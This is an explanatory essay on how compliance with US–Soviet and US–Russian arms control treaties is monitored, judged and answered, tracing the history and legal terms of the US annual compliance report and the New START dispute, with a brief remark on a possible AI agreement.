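# National compliance reports and joint treaty commissions: who judges violations in arms control, and who would under an AI agreement

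## Who decides whether an arms control treaty has been broken

In an arms control treaty, states agree to limit, reduce or give up particular weapons. In *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, Podvig and Woolf (2019) count five such agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union signed on their nuclear forces before the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and three more that the United States and Russia signed between 1993 and 2010. Each side accepted limits that could hurt it if the other cheated, and no court or inspectorate had authority over both to establish whether either had cheated.

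For more than fifty years, with some changes along the way, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) each monitored the other and decided for itself whether the other was keeping their arms control treaties. Either government could raise doubts in a joint commission, a standing body of the treaty parties that discusses compliance questions and acts only by agreement. Since 1984 the US government has also published its conclusions, in what became a regular compliance report to Congress.

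### From a photograph to a response

"Verification" often means all the work of checking on a treaty partner. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), a Congressional Research Service background report for the US Congress, uses the word this broadly, to cover everything from the treaty's wording to the handling of a suspected breach. It helps to distinguish four steps, because different people carry them out: monitoring, verification in a narrower sense, the judgment of compliance, and the response.

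Suppose that in the 1990s an American satellite photographs a truck carrying a cruise missile at a Russian base. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, then in force, bars both sides from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

Taking the photograph is monitoring, the collection of information about what another party is doing. Both countries would do this even without a treaty, because the same satellites supply basic intelligence about the other's forces. The treaty concerns only whether the missile flies too far, but intelligence officers will want to know much more about it, such as its accuracy.

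Verification is the use of the information collected to test whether a party is keeping the agreement. A photograph of a missile is not enough to verify a limit on range, because it does not show how far the missile can fly. The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* defines the range of a new cruise missile as the greatest distance it can fly in its standard design mode before it runs out of fuel, so analysts need to learn about its fuel, engine and test flights. They compare sources, discard the unreliable ones and combine the rest into an assessment that will still have gaps. More data can make that assessment worse if it conflicts with what they already have.

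How well analysts can judge compliance depends as much on the treaty's wording as on satellites. The 2002 Moscow Treaty required the United States and Russia each to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads on 31 December 2012, so neither could violate the limit before that date. The two countries also never agreed on a definition for counting the warheads. According to the Congressional Research Service, each side declared the number it wanted to count, and neither could confirm the other's figure.

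Political leaders then decide whether the evidence amounts to a breach. The Congressional Research Service calls this judgment of compliance "essentially a political, rather than technical, process". Leaders must interpret the treaty where it is vague and decide whether an uncertain activity is serious enough to matter.

Two Russian missiles show that technical facts alone do not always determine whether a state is accused of a violation. In 2007 Russia flight-tested its Topol-M intercontinental missile with several warheads instead of one and declared the result a new type, the RS-24. The 1991 START treaty prohibited adding warheads to an existing type. Podvig and Woolf write that the RS-24 would normally count as a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it otherwise could not have. The United States apparently made a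 political decision not to pursue the matter. In 2014, by contrast, it publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. The dispute was over whether a missile that Russia had flown to a prohibited range from a fixed launcher was the same missile that it put on trucks. Russia denied that it was, and the treaty ended in 2019.

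A government that believes it has found a breach must then decide how to respond. It can ask for an explanation, through ordinary diplomacy or in the joint commission. If the activity continues, it can change its own forces to register an objection or to offset the other side's gain. The most extreme response is to leave the treaty. Each of the main treaties gave a party the right to withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, so each party also judged for itself whether leaving was justified. The United States used this right to leave the ABM Treaty, a 1972 agreement on missile defences. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 and the United States withdrew on 13 June 2002.

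A government can also detect a violation and do nothing. Many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s expected that the United States would lack either the weapons or the will to respond, and they concluded that the treaties were a bad bargain however good the monitoring was.

In the 1970s, US officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. The Reagan administration thought this standard was too lax. It believed that the Soviet Union would break provisions even where it gained no military advantage, and that the United States would suffer politically if it ignored these violations. It therefore called for "effective verification", which would also cover lesser violations. The Congressional Research Service observes that, in Senate testimony, the two standards turned out to be much the same.

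### National technical means

Most of the information came from what the treaties call national technical means. These are a state's own satellites, radars, equipment for intercepting signals and other remote sensors, operated from outside the other country's territory. A satellite is of little use if the other side blinds it or keeps its missiles under covers, so the parties had to both permit these methods and protect them from interference.

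In Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (the ABM Treaty, 1972), the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to use their national technical means consistently with international law, not to interfere with the other's, and not to use deliberate concealment that would impede verification. In effect, each government agreed to leave the other's reconnaissance satellites alone. The Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, signed the same day, contains the same promise, as do the INF Treaty, START and New START (2010). The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the text of New START.

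The promise not to conceal weapons had exceptions. The 1972 agreements did not require the parties to change their current construction or assembly practices. New START allowed concealment at intercontinental missile bases and shelters against the weather, but prohibited concealment at test ranges. Covering a long-range missile was therefore allowed at its base but might well be a breach at a test range.

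The promise was also vague at first, because the 1972 agreements did not specify which activities would impede a satellite or a radar. The SALT II Treaty of 1979, which never came into force, went further. It banned the deliberate denial of telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight, where this would impede verification. But it did not specify which data the other side needed, so the country that ran the test decided that for itself. The *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I* (START) closed most of this gap. It required each side to give full access to its telemetry and hand over tapes after each flight test, though each could withhold data on up to eleven flights a year.

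From the late 1980s, the parties made some missiles easier for satellites to see. Under the INF Treaty, either side could ask the other to open the roofs of the missile shelters at a chosen base. Within six hours, the other side had to do so and move the missiles into the open, where they had to stay until twelve hours after the request. Each party could make six such requests a year. The rule applied to bases for longer-range mobile missiles, which the treaty permitted, and made it harder to hide banned missiles there. The INF Treaty and START also required the parties to exchange data and allow inspections on their territory. After the INF inspections ended in 2001, both sides relied on national technical means alone to monitor compliance, which is one reason the later dispute over the 9M729 missile was so hard to settle.

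### Two parties and no judge

Inspections and data exchanges gave each side more information, but each government still judged for itself whether the other had complied. Podvig and Woolf explain that the US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties, unlike many multilateral conventions, set up no autonomous organisation to collect data, settle disputes or enforce the rules. Even the inspectors worked for one party or the other. The treaties instead set up a commission in which the two governments could talk.

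| Treaty | Date of signature | In force | Subject | Joint commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 26 May 1972 | From 3 October 1972, for a term of five years | Launchers for long-range missiles, on land and on submarines | Standing Consultative Commission |
| ABM Treaty (also part of SALT I) | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 to 13 June 2002 | Defences against long-range missiles | Standing Consultative Commission |
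| INF Treaty | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 to 2 August 2019 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Special Verification Commission |
| START | 31 July 1991 | 1994 to 5 December 2009 | Long-range missiles, heavy bombers and their warheads | Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission |
| New START | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026 | Long-range missiles, heavy bombers and their warheads, at lower limits | Bilateral Consultative Commission |

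The Standing Consultative Commission's task was to "consider" questions of compliance. For the INF and START commissions, the parties changed the verb to "resolve", but this gave the commissions no new powers. Each commission consisted of the two governments, so neither could outvote the other, and a question stayed open as long as either wanted it open. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research and advocacy group, notes that the Standing Consultative Commission also had no power to impose sanctions on a party that broke the treaty.

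Two hostile governments could accept this arrangement partly because it put less of their security at stake than it appears. Several of the treaties, in Podvig and Woolf's account, mostly ratified forces that each side would have chosen anyway, so a violation would have brought little military gain. The parties also designed the treaties to survive a significant violation and leave the injured side enough time to respond. When a violation was survivable, a commission had an advantage over a court, because its members could trade technical data and devise compromises that neither side had to call a defeat. But nothing in the treaty can produce a compromise when political leaders do not want one.

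### The general rule in international law

States normally judge for themselves in this way. The Arbitral Tribunal's *Air Services Agreement Case* (1978), a much-cited statement of the rule, decided a dispute about airline passengers. Under a 1946 agreement and a later exchange of notes, US airlines could fly from the US west coast to Paris via London. In 1978 Pan American planned to move its passengers to a smaller aircraft in London. France considered this a breach, and in early May its authorities refused to let the passengers off in Paris. The United States proposed arbitration, and within days it also began a procedure to bar French airlines from flying to the west coast via Montreal.

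The tribunal decided that the change of aircraft was lawful and, separately, that the United States had been entitled to act before anyone had ruled on the dispute. It explained in its award that, unless a treaty or an international organisation provides otherwise, "each State establishes for itself its legal situation vis-à-vis other States".

A state has the right to reach its own view, but that view may be wrong and does not bind anyone else. France had judged for itself and turned out to be wrong. A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation, but that a state may take to bring a wrongdoer back into compliance. The International Law Commission's *Countermeasures*, a commentary by the UN body that works on codifying international law, explains that a state that takes one on its own assessment does so at its own risk, and becomes the wrongdoer if the assessment is mistaken.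 The Arbitral Tribunal also worried about escalation, and wrote that a state taking countermeasures should bet on the other side's wisdom, not its weakness.

States can agree to give up this freedom. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, must obtain authorisation through its dispute system before they retaliate. The nuclear treaties had no such requirement, and the last of them, New START, ended with a legal disagreement that nobody had the authority to settle. In 2023 President Putin announced that Russia would suspend its participation in the treaty. The US State Department called the suspension "legally invalid" and announced countermeasures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). Russia still stayed out of parts of the verification system until the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

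### Treaties with a standing agency

Some multilateral treaties do have an independent body. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna employs its own inspectors, who check that states without nuclear weapons are keeping their promise under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to divert nuclear material to make them. The agency's Board of Governors, made up of a few dozen member states, can find that a state has not complied and report it to the UN Security Council. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague does comparable work for the Chemical Weapons Convention. A party to that convention may also request a challenge inspection, in which OPCW inspectors visit a suspected site in another country. In these systems, the evidence comes from people who work for neither the accuser nor the accused, and a formal conclusion needs the support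 of many governments. In a joint commission, by contrast, the accuser supplies the evidence and the accused can refuse the conclusion. The difference is limited, though, because the boards that decide consist of governments with their own interests, and any penalty still depends on what states are willing to do.

No states have yet concluded an agreement limiting AI development, though several groups have drafted one. States that signed such an agreement could each judge the others' compliance and take their suspicions to a joint commission, as Washington and Moscow did, or they could hand the judgment to an agency.

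## How the US compliance report began and became annual

The US government's first public accounts of Soviet compliance were reassuring. In February 1978, while negotiators were still working on SALT II, the Carter administration sent the Senate Foreign Relations Committee a review of Soviet compliance with the SALT I agreements of 1972. For several years, critics had accused the Soviet Union of cheating on those agreements, and the Senate would soon have to consider a second treaty that relied on much the same monitoring. The review covered the questions each side had raised in the Standing Consultative Commission. On every question Washington had raised, the administration concluded that the Soviet activity had stopped or that further information had removed its concern. The State Department published an updated version in July 1979, a month after Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, and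 again found no reason for alarm.

Both documents came from an administration that wanted the Senate's consent to SALT II, so they deserve as much caution as the later reports that alleged violations. The Senate never voted on the treaty, and the administration did not make the reviews regular.

### The report of January 1984

President Reagan took office in 1981 as a critic of SALT II, and that year his administration made clear that it would not ratify the treaty. He later told Congress that growing concern about Soviet noncompliance had led him to set up a senior group on the subject in 1982 (message reproduced in Reagan Library, 1984). The accompanying fact sheet describes an interagency Arms Control Verification Committee chaired by his national security adviser. This is presumably the same group, although the fact sheet dates its creation to around the start of 1983.

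Congress also required the President, in the Arms Control and Disarmament Act for fiscal year 1984, to report on the Soviet Union's "compliance or noncompliance" with the arms control agreements it had joined. The requirement covered no other country. Reagan submitted his report on 23 January 1984, with findings on seven issues. His second report, a year later, covered the same seven issues and made two of the findings firmer (covering message reproduced in Reagan Library 1985).

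| Issue | Agreement | Finding, January 1984 | Finding, February 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons programme; part in the use of toxins and chemicals in Laos, Kampuchea (Cambodia) and Afghanistan | Biological Weapons Convention; Geneva Protocol | Repeated violations | Reaffirmed |
| Inadequate notice of the military exercise Zapad-81 | Helsinki Final Act | Violation of a political commitment | Reaffirmed |
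| Large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia | ABM Treaty | "Almost certainly" a violation | Violation |
| Encryption of missile test data | SALT II | Violation | Reaffirmed |
| Testing of the SS-X-25 missile | SALT II | Probable violation of the limit of one new missile type; if the missile was not a new type, violation of a rule on warhead weight | Violation of the limit of one new type |
| Suspected deployment of the banned SS-16 missile | SALT II | Probable violation | Reaffirmed |
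| Underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Likely violation | Reaffirmed |

Only the findings on biological and chemical weapons and on the Krasnoyarsk radar concerned treaties in force. The others concerned the Helsinki Final Act, which was a political document, and SALT II and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which neither country had ratified. The administration argued that a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose while ratification is pending. On this reasoning, Soviet encryption of missile data broke a legal obligation until 1981, when the United States announced that it would not ratify SALT II, and only a political commitment after that.

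According to the Reagan Library fact sheet, US officials had already discussed all of these activities with the Soviet Union, in the Standing Consultative Commission or through diplomatic protests, without getting Moscow to stop them. The Soviet government responded publicly before the end of the month. It rejected the charges and accused the United States of circumventing SALT II with its new missiles in Western Europe, violating the ABM Treaty with large early-warning radars, and hiding Minuteman missile silos under Air Force shelters. Soviet delegates had already raised the shelters in the commission in the 1970s.

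### An outside study and a yearly duty

The next report Congress received came not from the administration but from the General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament, a bipartisan panel that advised the President. The committee had spent a year studying Soviet conduct between 1958 and 1983, and Congress asked for its study in amendments to the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 1985. On 10 October 1984, Reagan forwarded a public summary written by the committee with his *Letter to the Speaker of the House* (1984). The full version, which contained much secret intelligence, went only to the two congressional intelligence committees.

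Reagan told Congress that no government agency had formally reviewed or approved the study's methods or conclusions. The panel had also looked beyond treaty obligations to unilateral political commitments and statements of policy. Yet in March 1987, in *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance*, Reagan (1987) counted the study among the "four reports" he had provided. Without repeating his earlier caveat, he wrote that together they gave "a clear picture of the continuing pattern of Soviet violations".

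The Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1985 also required the administration itself to report further, in classified and unclassified form, on a wider range of questions. Reagan responded with the report of 1 February 1985. It added findings that the Soviet Union had violated the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, because radioactive debris from its underground tests had drifted across the border, and had probably violated the ABM Treaty by testing air defence equipment together with missile defence equipment.

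In the same report, the administration found the Soviet Union in compliance with the SALT I rules on reusing dismantled missile sites and on converting old missile submarines. It reversed the first finding later that year. In his report of 23 December 1985, Reagan listed the SALT I Interim Agreement among the agreements the Soviet Union had violated, and in the 1987 message he explained that Soviet forces were using former SS-7 missile sites to support the new SS-25.

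By December 1985 the report was required every year. The notes to Title 22 of the U.S. Code list two laws from that year. One, of 16 August, dealt with reports on adherence to and compliance with arms control agreements in general. The other, Public Law 99-145 of 8 November, dealt with an annual presidential report on Soviet compliance. Reagan cited it as the mandate for both of his 1987 reports, which he sent to Congress in March and December after sending none in 1986.

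Meanwhile, the findings had become grounds for changing policy. On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would stop observing the SALT I Interim Agreement and SALT II, citing the pattern of Soviet noncompliance as the main reason. The United States exceeded the SALT II limits that November, when it deployed its 131st heavy bomber equipped for cruise missiles. The March 1987 report still summarised the Soviet violations of the two agreements in its introduction but no longer made formal findings on them.

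In the December report the administration left them out altogether. It also dropped the Helsinki issue, because new rules on military exercises had replaced the old ones and the Soviet Union had so far followed the new ones. It added an ABM Treaty violation involving missile defence radar equipment at an electronics plant in Gomel. Reagan (1987) presented these findings in *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives* on 2 December, six days before he and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty.

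The reports give only Washington's summaries of the Soviet replies. Moscow maintained that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking objects in space, a position it later abandoned. It blamed a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat, while the United States blamed an accident at a banned biological weapons facility. It denied that the SS-25 was a new type of missile. When the United States complained about radioactive debris from two tests in 1987, Moscow gave explanations that Reagan called "completely unacceptable" without telling the public what they were. Readers of the unclassified reports could therefore learn that Moscow disputed a charge, but seldom on what evidence.

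### From the White House to the State Department

The State Department now writes the report, but the early ones came from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a separate agency that Congress later merged into the State Department, according to Ford (2020). Ford was the assistant secretary of state responsible for the reports when he wrote this history of them, *Russian Arms Control Compliance*.

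Documents from the 1980s show that the report was more of a White House product. Reagan submitted the reports in his own name. In early 1987 he also set out that year's findings in a secret order, since published as the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. His national security adviser, Frank Carlucci, wrote in a covering memorandum that the order reflected "the President's judgments" and that these would go into the report to Congress. The findings were the President's, although the Arms Control Verification Committee had analysed the issues and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency may well have done much of the drafting.

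The same order includes a paragraph, then marked confidential, in which Reagan directed officials to use their briefings to keep up pressure on the Soviet Union, build support for American responses, and draw attention to the need for better verification. He also noted that the United States had already raised with Moscow every issue in the public version. The administration thus treated the report as a tool of policy as well as a record, though this does not make the findings wrong.

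Congress changed who prepared the report in stages, which are dated in the notes to the U.S. Code. In December 1993, two years after the Soviet Union dissolved, it repealed the separate report on Soviet compliance. In April 1994 it created a single annual report, which the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was to prepare for the President. In October 1998 it replaced the director with the Secretary of State, effective 1 April 1999, as part of the agency's merger into the State Department.

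The 1998 amendment also strengthened the intelligence agencies' position. Until then the report's author only had to consult the Director of Central Intelligence, but since 1999 the Secretary of State has needed the intelligence chief's agreement. The Secretary must also consult the Secretary of Energy, the Secretary of Defense and the country's most senior military officer, but does not need their agreement.

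### What the law requires now

Section 2593a of Title 22 now requires the President to submit the report by 15 April each year (31 January until a change in 2002) to the foreign affairs, armed services and intelligence committees of both houses of Congress. The Secretary of State prepares it, and the Director of National Intelligence, who took over as head of the intelligence community, must now concur.

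When there is a question about another state's compliance, the report must describe the issue and the efforts to resolve it, assess any damage to American security, and recommend steps in response. In 1999 Congress required the report to identify every such question, in unclassified form as far as practicable. It also required later reports to keep discussing each significant question until it is resolved and the administration has told Congress how. An administration therefore cannot lawfully drop an awkward case from the report, although it can move the discussion to a classified annex.

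The law also requires the report to assess in detail whether the United States is keeping its own obligations, and to list the substantive questions raised about its conduct in the past year and any corrective action. In January 1984, Reagan had simply assured Congress that the United States was carrying out its obligations and commitments.

For a long time the executive branch did not treat the deadline as binding. Ford names no edition between 2005 and 2010, and the 2010 report covered Russian restrictions on observation flights going back to 2004. That report came out at the end of July, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2010), and the 2014 report also came out in July. In 2013 Congress added a requirement for an annual briefing. In 2015 it replaced this with a stronger requirement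 that the Director of National Intelligence submit a separate assessment of other countries' compliance by 15 June if the President misses the April deadline.

Publication has since become more punctual, though one 2019 report is dated August. *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* (Kimball, 2020) reported that the State Department issued a summary on 15 April 2020, and *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) gave the same date for the following year's report. The 2022 and 2023 editions also came out in April. An April date does not always mean that the full report was available. In April 2020 the department released only an unclassified executive summary, while the full text was still going through declassification review.

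### From one adversary to many states

The early reports covered only the Soviet Union. Its breakup left several successor states with inherited obligations, and Washington was shifting its attention to the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Ford quotes the 1993 report as calling this spread "a major concern" because several nations were disregarding their commitments. After the 1994 law, the reports began to assess other countries under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe.

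A 1999 amendment brought political commitments back into the report, such as the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier states to restrict missile exports. The 2003 edition was the first to assess such commitments after the amendment. The 2005 edition added the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights over its members' territory.

Ford reads the series as a record of Moscow's conduct improving as the Cold War ended and worsening under Putin. The findings broadly fit that account, but the reports' contents also depended on what Congress asked for and what each administration chose to make public. Nuclear testing, for example, disappeared from the unclassified reports for several years before returning in 2010. The 2020 report was the first unclassified edition to question whether Russia had kept its 1991 and 1992 promises on short-range nuclear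 weapons, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. These promises still had a chapter in the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023), but the 2025 table of contents lists none. When a subject is missing from the public text, that is therefore only weak evidence that the concern has gone away.

### The 2025 edition and the missing 2026 one

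The U.S. State Department published the latest edition, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*, in April 2025. It is 51 pages long and mainly covers events in 2024. The second Trump administration issued it and noted in the introduction that it covered the previous administration's time in office. Some findings may appear only in annexes classified secret or top secret.

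The report first covers the United States, then nuclear, missile, chemical, biological and conventional agreements. It has individual entries for nine foreign countries: Armenia, Burma, China, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Uzbekistan. A separate report in an appendix covers Russia's conduct under New START.

The entries vary widely in substance. The department found that Iran had not made a nuclear weapon in 2024 but was violating its duty to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of checks on nuclear material. Iran had not cooperated fully with the agency's investigation of possible undeclared material and had not supplied early design information on new facilities. Much of the supporting detail comes from the IAEA's own reports, and the bilateral disputes with Moscow had no comparable source. The entry on Burma contains no new concern or analysis. It refers back to suspicions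 about past nuclear work that the department had set out in 2011 and 2012, and it probably remains because the rules require unresolved questions to stay in the report.

The United States reported that it had complied with all of its obligations. The department wrote that when other countries had formally raised a "legitimate compliance concern", the United States had reviewed the matter "to confirm" that its actions were in compliance. The law calls for a list of the questions that other governments raised during the year, but the public text does not include one. The department acknowledged that since 2023 the United States had withheld data, notifications and missile telemetry from Russia under New START and had stopped facilitating Russian inspections. The department itself judged all of these steps to be lawful countermeasures against Russian violations.

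A new edition was due on 15 April 2026, but none appears to have been published by early December. If the President missed the deadline, the law required a separate assessment from the Director of National Intelligence by 15 June.

In 2026 the administration made a serious new accusation in a speech rather than in a compliance report. On 6 February Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* describes this as the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. The August 2019 compliance report had raised only "concerns" about Chinese activities related to testing. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*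 pointed out that the State Department's April 2025 report had not mentioned the alleged tests.

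## What a finding says and what it allows

In the introduction to its 2025 compliance report, the U.S. State Department uses "violation" to mean something a state has done, or failed to do, that in the US government's judgment breaks its obligations under an agreement. The department also calls this "non-compliance", and it uses both terms only for legally binding agreements.

Often the United States has reason to believe that a state did not comply during the reporting period, but doubts about the facts or the law prevent a determination. The department then records a "compliance concern".

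Many arms control promises are political commitments, which do not bind governments under international law. The department uses the term "adherence" instead of "compliance" for these commitments.

| | The United States has reached a determination | Doubt about facts or law remains |
|---|---|---|
| Legally binding agreement | Violation, or non-compliance | Compliance concern |
| Political commitment | Non-adherence | Adherence concern |

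The department can use several of these terms in a single entry. In the 2025 edition it found that North Korea was violating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when it announced its withdrawal in 2003, and that North Korea is still violating its safeguards obligations. The department also found that North Korea is not adhering to three political documents, the most recent of which is the joint statement from the 2018 Singapore summit.

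The department makes no findings about breaches that have not begun, though it may warn of a risk. In June 2024 Russia and North Korea signed a treaty that provides for cooperation on peaceful nuclear energy, among other fields. The department made no finding against Russia but warned that nuclear cooperation "could implicate" Russia's own non-proliferation obligations, depending on the form it took.

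The reports of the 1980s instead graded their accusations by likelihood, with terms such as "probable", "likely" and "almost certainly", so readers could tell roughly how sure the administration was. A "compliance concern" can cover anything from a reasonable suspicion to a near certainty, unless the department adds detail in the text. But "probable violation" sounds like a verdict even when the evidence falls short of one, and under the current terms, officials must say whether they have reached a determination. The Reagan administration also applied the word "violation" to the Helsinki Final Act, a political document. The current definitions would class a breach of that document as non-adherence.

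### Three invented cases

Under the American definitions, whether a country has a compliance concern or a finding of violation depends on its own doubts, even if the accused country disagrees. Suppose a treaty limits countries A and B to 100 "deployed" missile launchers each but does not define "deployed". Satellite photographs show that B has 103 launchers, five of them empty during repairs, and nobody disputes the count. If A's lawyers cannot decide whether an empty launcher is deployed, A has a compliance concern. If they decide that it is, the same photographs support a finding of violation, even though B reads the treaty differently.

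Now suppose the treaty plainly bans producing nerve agents, and B has bought equipment that could make either nerve agents or pesticides. A knows what the treaty means but not what B is making, so this too is a compliance concern. Iran's entry under the Biological Weapons Convention resembles this case. In the 2024 edition, the U.S. State Department wrote that it had difficulty telling some of Iran's permitted work on public health, medicines and biodefence from work the convention prohibits.

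Finally, suppose that B's president promises in a joint statement not to test a certain missile, and then tests it on live television. The facts are certain and the promise was clear, but B has broken no legal obligation, so A can find only non-adherence. Real political promises are often vaguer. Several nuclear powers have declared moratoria on nuclear testing without saying what counts as a test, and the United States judges their adherence by its own understanding of the term.

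### Too vague to act on?

Some readers want the reports to list fewer concerns and give more verdicts. In *Annual Compliance Report*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, Spring and Dodge (2012) called that year's State Department report "an exercise in ambiguity". It was about a third as long as the 2005 edition and reached few firm conclusions. On biological weapons, for example, the department reported that Russian organisations were still doing work that had both civilian and military uses, but found it "unclear" whether Russia had met its obligations. Spring and Dodge complained that the department had not even raised the matter with Moscow. They wanted Congress to demand a more thorough analysis and a statement of what the United States would do about each case.

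They blamed a government culture that was too quick to tolerate violations. They also offered a less political explanation, that the United States might have too few satellites, sensors and intelligence resources to reach conclusions. If so, firmer language would only hide how weak the evidence is, and the remedy is better monitoring.

Governments also have a legal reason for caution. The State Department notes in its definitions that violations "may give rise to international legal remedies", but a government that uses such a remedy based on a mistaken finding can itself violate international law.

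A firm finding also does not settle what to do. When the State Department accused Russia of breaking New START in January 2023, the Heritage Foundation commentary *The Russians Aren't Complying With the New START Nuclear Arms Control Treaty* (2023) accepted the charge but asked the President, "what are you really going to do about it?"

### What a government may do about a breach

A finding does not change either side's obligations. A government needs a separate legal ground to lawfully stop performing a treaty, and international law offers several. Where no court or agency has authority over the dispute, a government can invoke any of these grounds on its own judgment of the facts. A government needs no legal ground for responses that break no obligation, such as cutting aid or building weapons that the treaty does not limit.

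Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, lets a party to a two-state treaty invoke a "material breach" by the other party as a ground for terminating the treaty or suspending all or part of it. A material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not allow or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary law.

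A material breach is defined by the importance of the provision violated, not by the size of the violation. Exceeding a central weapons limit by a small amount might therefore be a material breach, while a long series of late notifications might not.

Treaties with many parties have stricter rules. The other parties can suspend or end the treaty if they all agree. A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the wrongdoer. Any other party can suspend its obligations if one state's breach radically changes the position of all the others. Disarmament treaties are the usual example of this last case, because each state gives up weapons on the understanding that the rest will too.

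Under Article 45, a state also loses its right to rely on a breach if it knows the facts and then agrees that the treaty remains in force, or acquiesces by its conduct. A government that has published a finding can hardly say later that it did not know the facts, so continuing with the treaty for years afterwards may weaken its case.

Countermeasures are a more limited response. The treaty stays in force, and the injured state temporarily withholds something that it owes the other side. In its commentary on the rules of state responsibility, the International Law Commission (2001) sets out the conditions:

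- **Notice.** The injured state must call on the other to comply, notify it of the planned countermeasures and offer to negotiate. It may act before giving that notice if it urgently needs to preserve its rights.
- **Proportionality.** The countermeasures must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake.
- **Reversibility.** As far as possible, the injured state must choose measures that it can undo. The purpose is to bring the other state back into compliance and not to punish it, so the measures must end once it complies.

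A government can be right about a violation and still break the law in its response. The commission cites a dispute over dams on the Danube, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1997. Hungary had refused to complete a joint project it had agreed with Czechoslovakia in 1977, and the court held that this was an unjustified breach. But it also ruled that Czechoslovakia's response, diverting the river, was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river's resources.

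A government can also leave a treaty under its withdrawal clause, as Article 54 of the Vienna Convention allows. The nuclear treaties require "extraordinary events" for withdrawal, but these need not include a violation. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States left both the ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty when it judged that they no longer served its security. It had accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, but its case for leaving the ABM Treaty did not depend on a Russian violation.

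Article 62 provides one more ground, a fundamental change of circumstances. The original circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot rely on a change that results from its own breach. The United States used this ground in December 2023, when it suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. It cited Russia's withdrawal from that treaty a month earlier and Russia's war against Ukraine, another party.

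Reagan needed none of these grounds when he decided in May 1986 to stop observing the SALT limits. The five-year SALT I Interim Agreement had expired in 1977 and neither country had ratified SALT II, so the United States was observing both sets of limits as a matter of policy. The findings of Soviet noncompliance therefore served as a political justification. Reagan did not have to show that the breaches were material or that exceeding the limits was a proportionate response.

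### The dispute over New START

In the New START dispute, which began in 2022, the United States and Russia each made legal findings against the other. They had agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an account published for the American Society of International Law, describes what followed. The United States decided in June 2022 not to renew the pause, and on 8 August it notified Russia that it intended to carry out an inspection. Russia responded by exempting all of its facilities from inspection, citing a clause in the treaty's protocol that allows temporary exemptions. It argued that US visa and travel restrictions were keeping its inspectors from reaching American sites.

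The treaty's joint commission, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, was due to discuss inspections in Cairo from 29 November. Shortly before the meeting, Russia postponed it, blaming the United States for the state of relations between the two countries, and then refused to set a new date. The protocol required the commission to meet within 45 days of the date originally proposed.

The United States announced its finding on 31 January 2023, in an annual report on New START that the Senate had required in 2010 as a condition of its consent to the treaty. Each January, the administration had to either certify that Russia was complying or discuss Russia's noncompliance in detail.

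The State Department found that Russia had broken its obligations to allow inspections and to hold the commission meeting on time. It rejected Russia's use of the exemption clause, which it said was meant for specific conditions at specific facilities. Russia had not named any. The two governments agreed that Russia had refused the inspections and disagreed only about whether the treaty allowed it to. As with the empty launchers in the invented case, American officials decided the legal question themselves and declared a violation.

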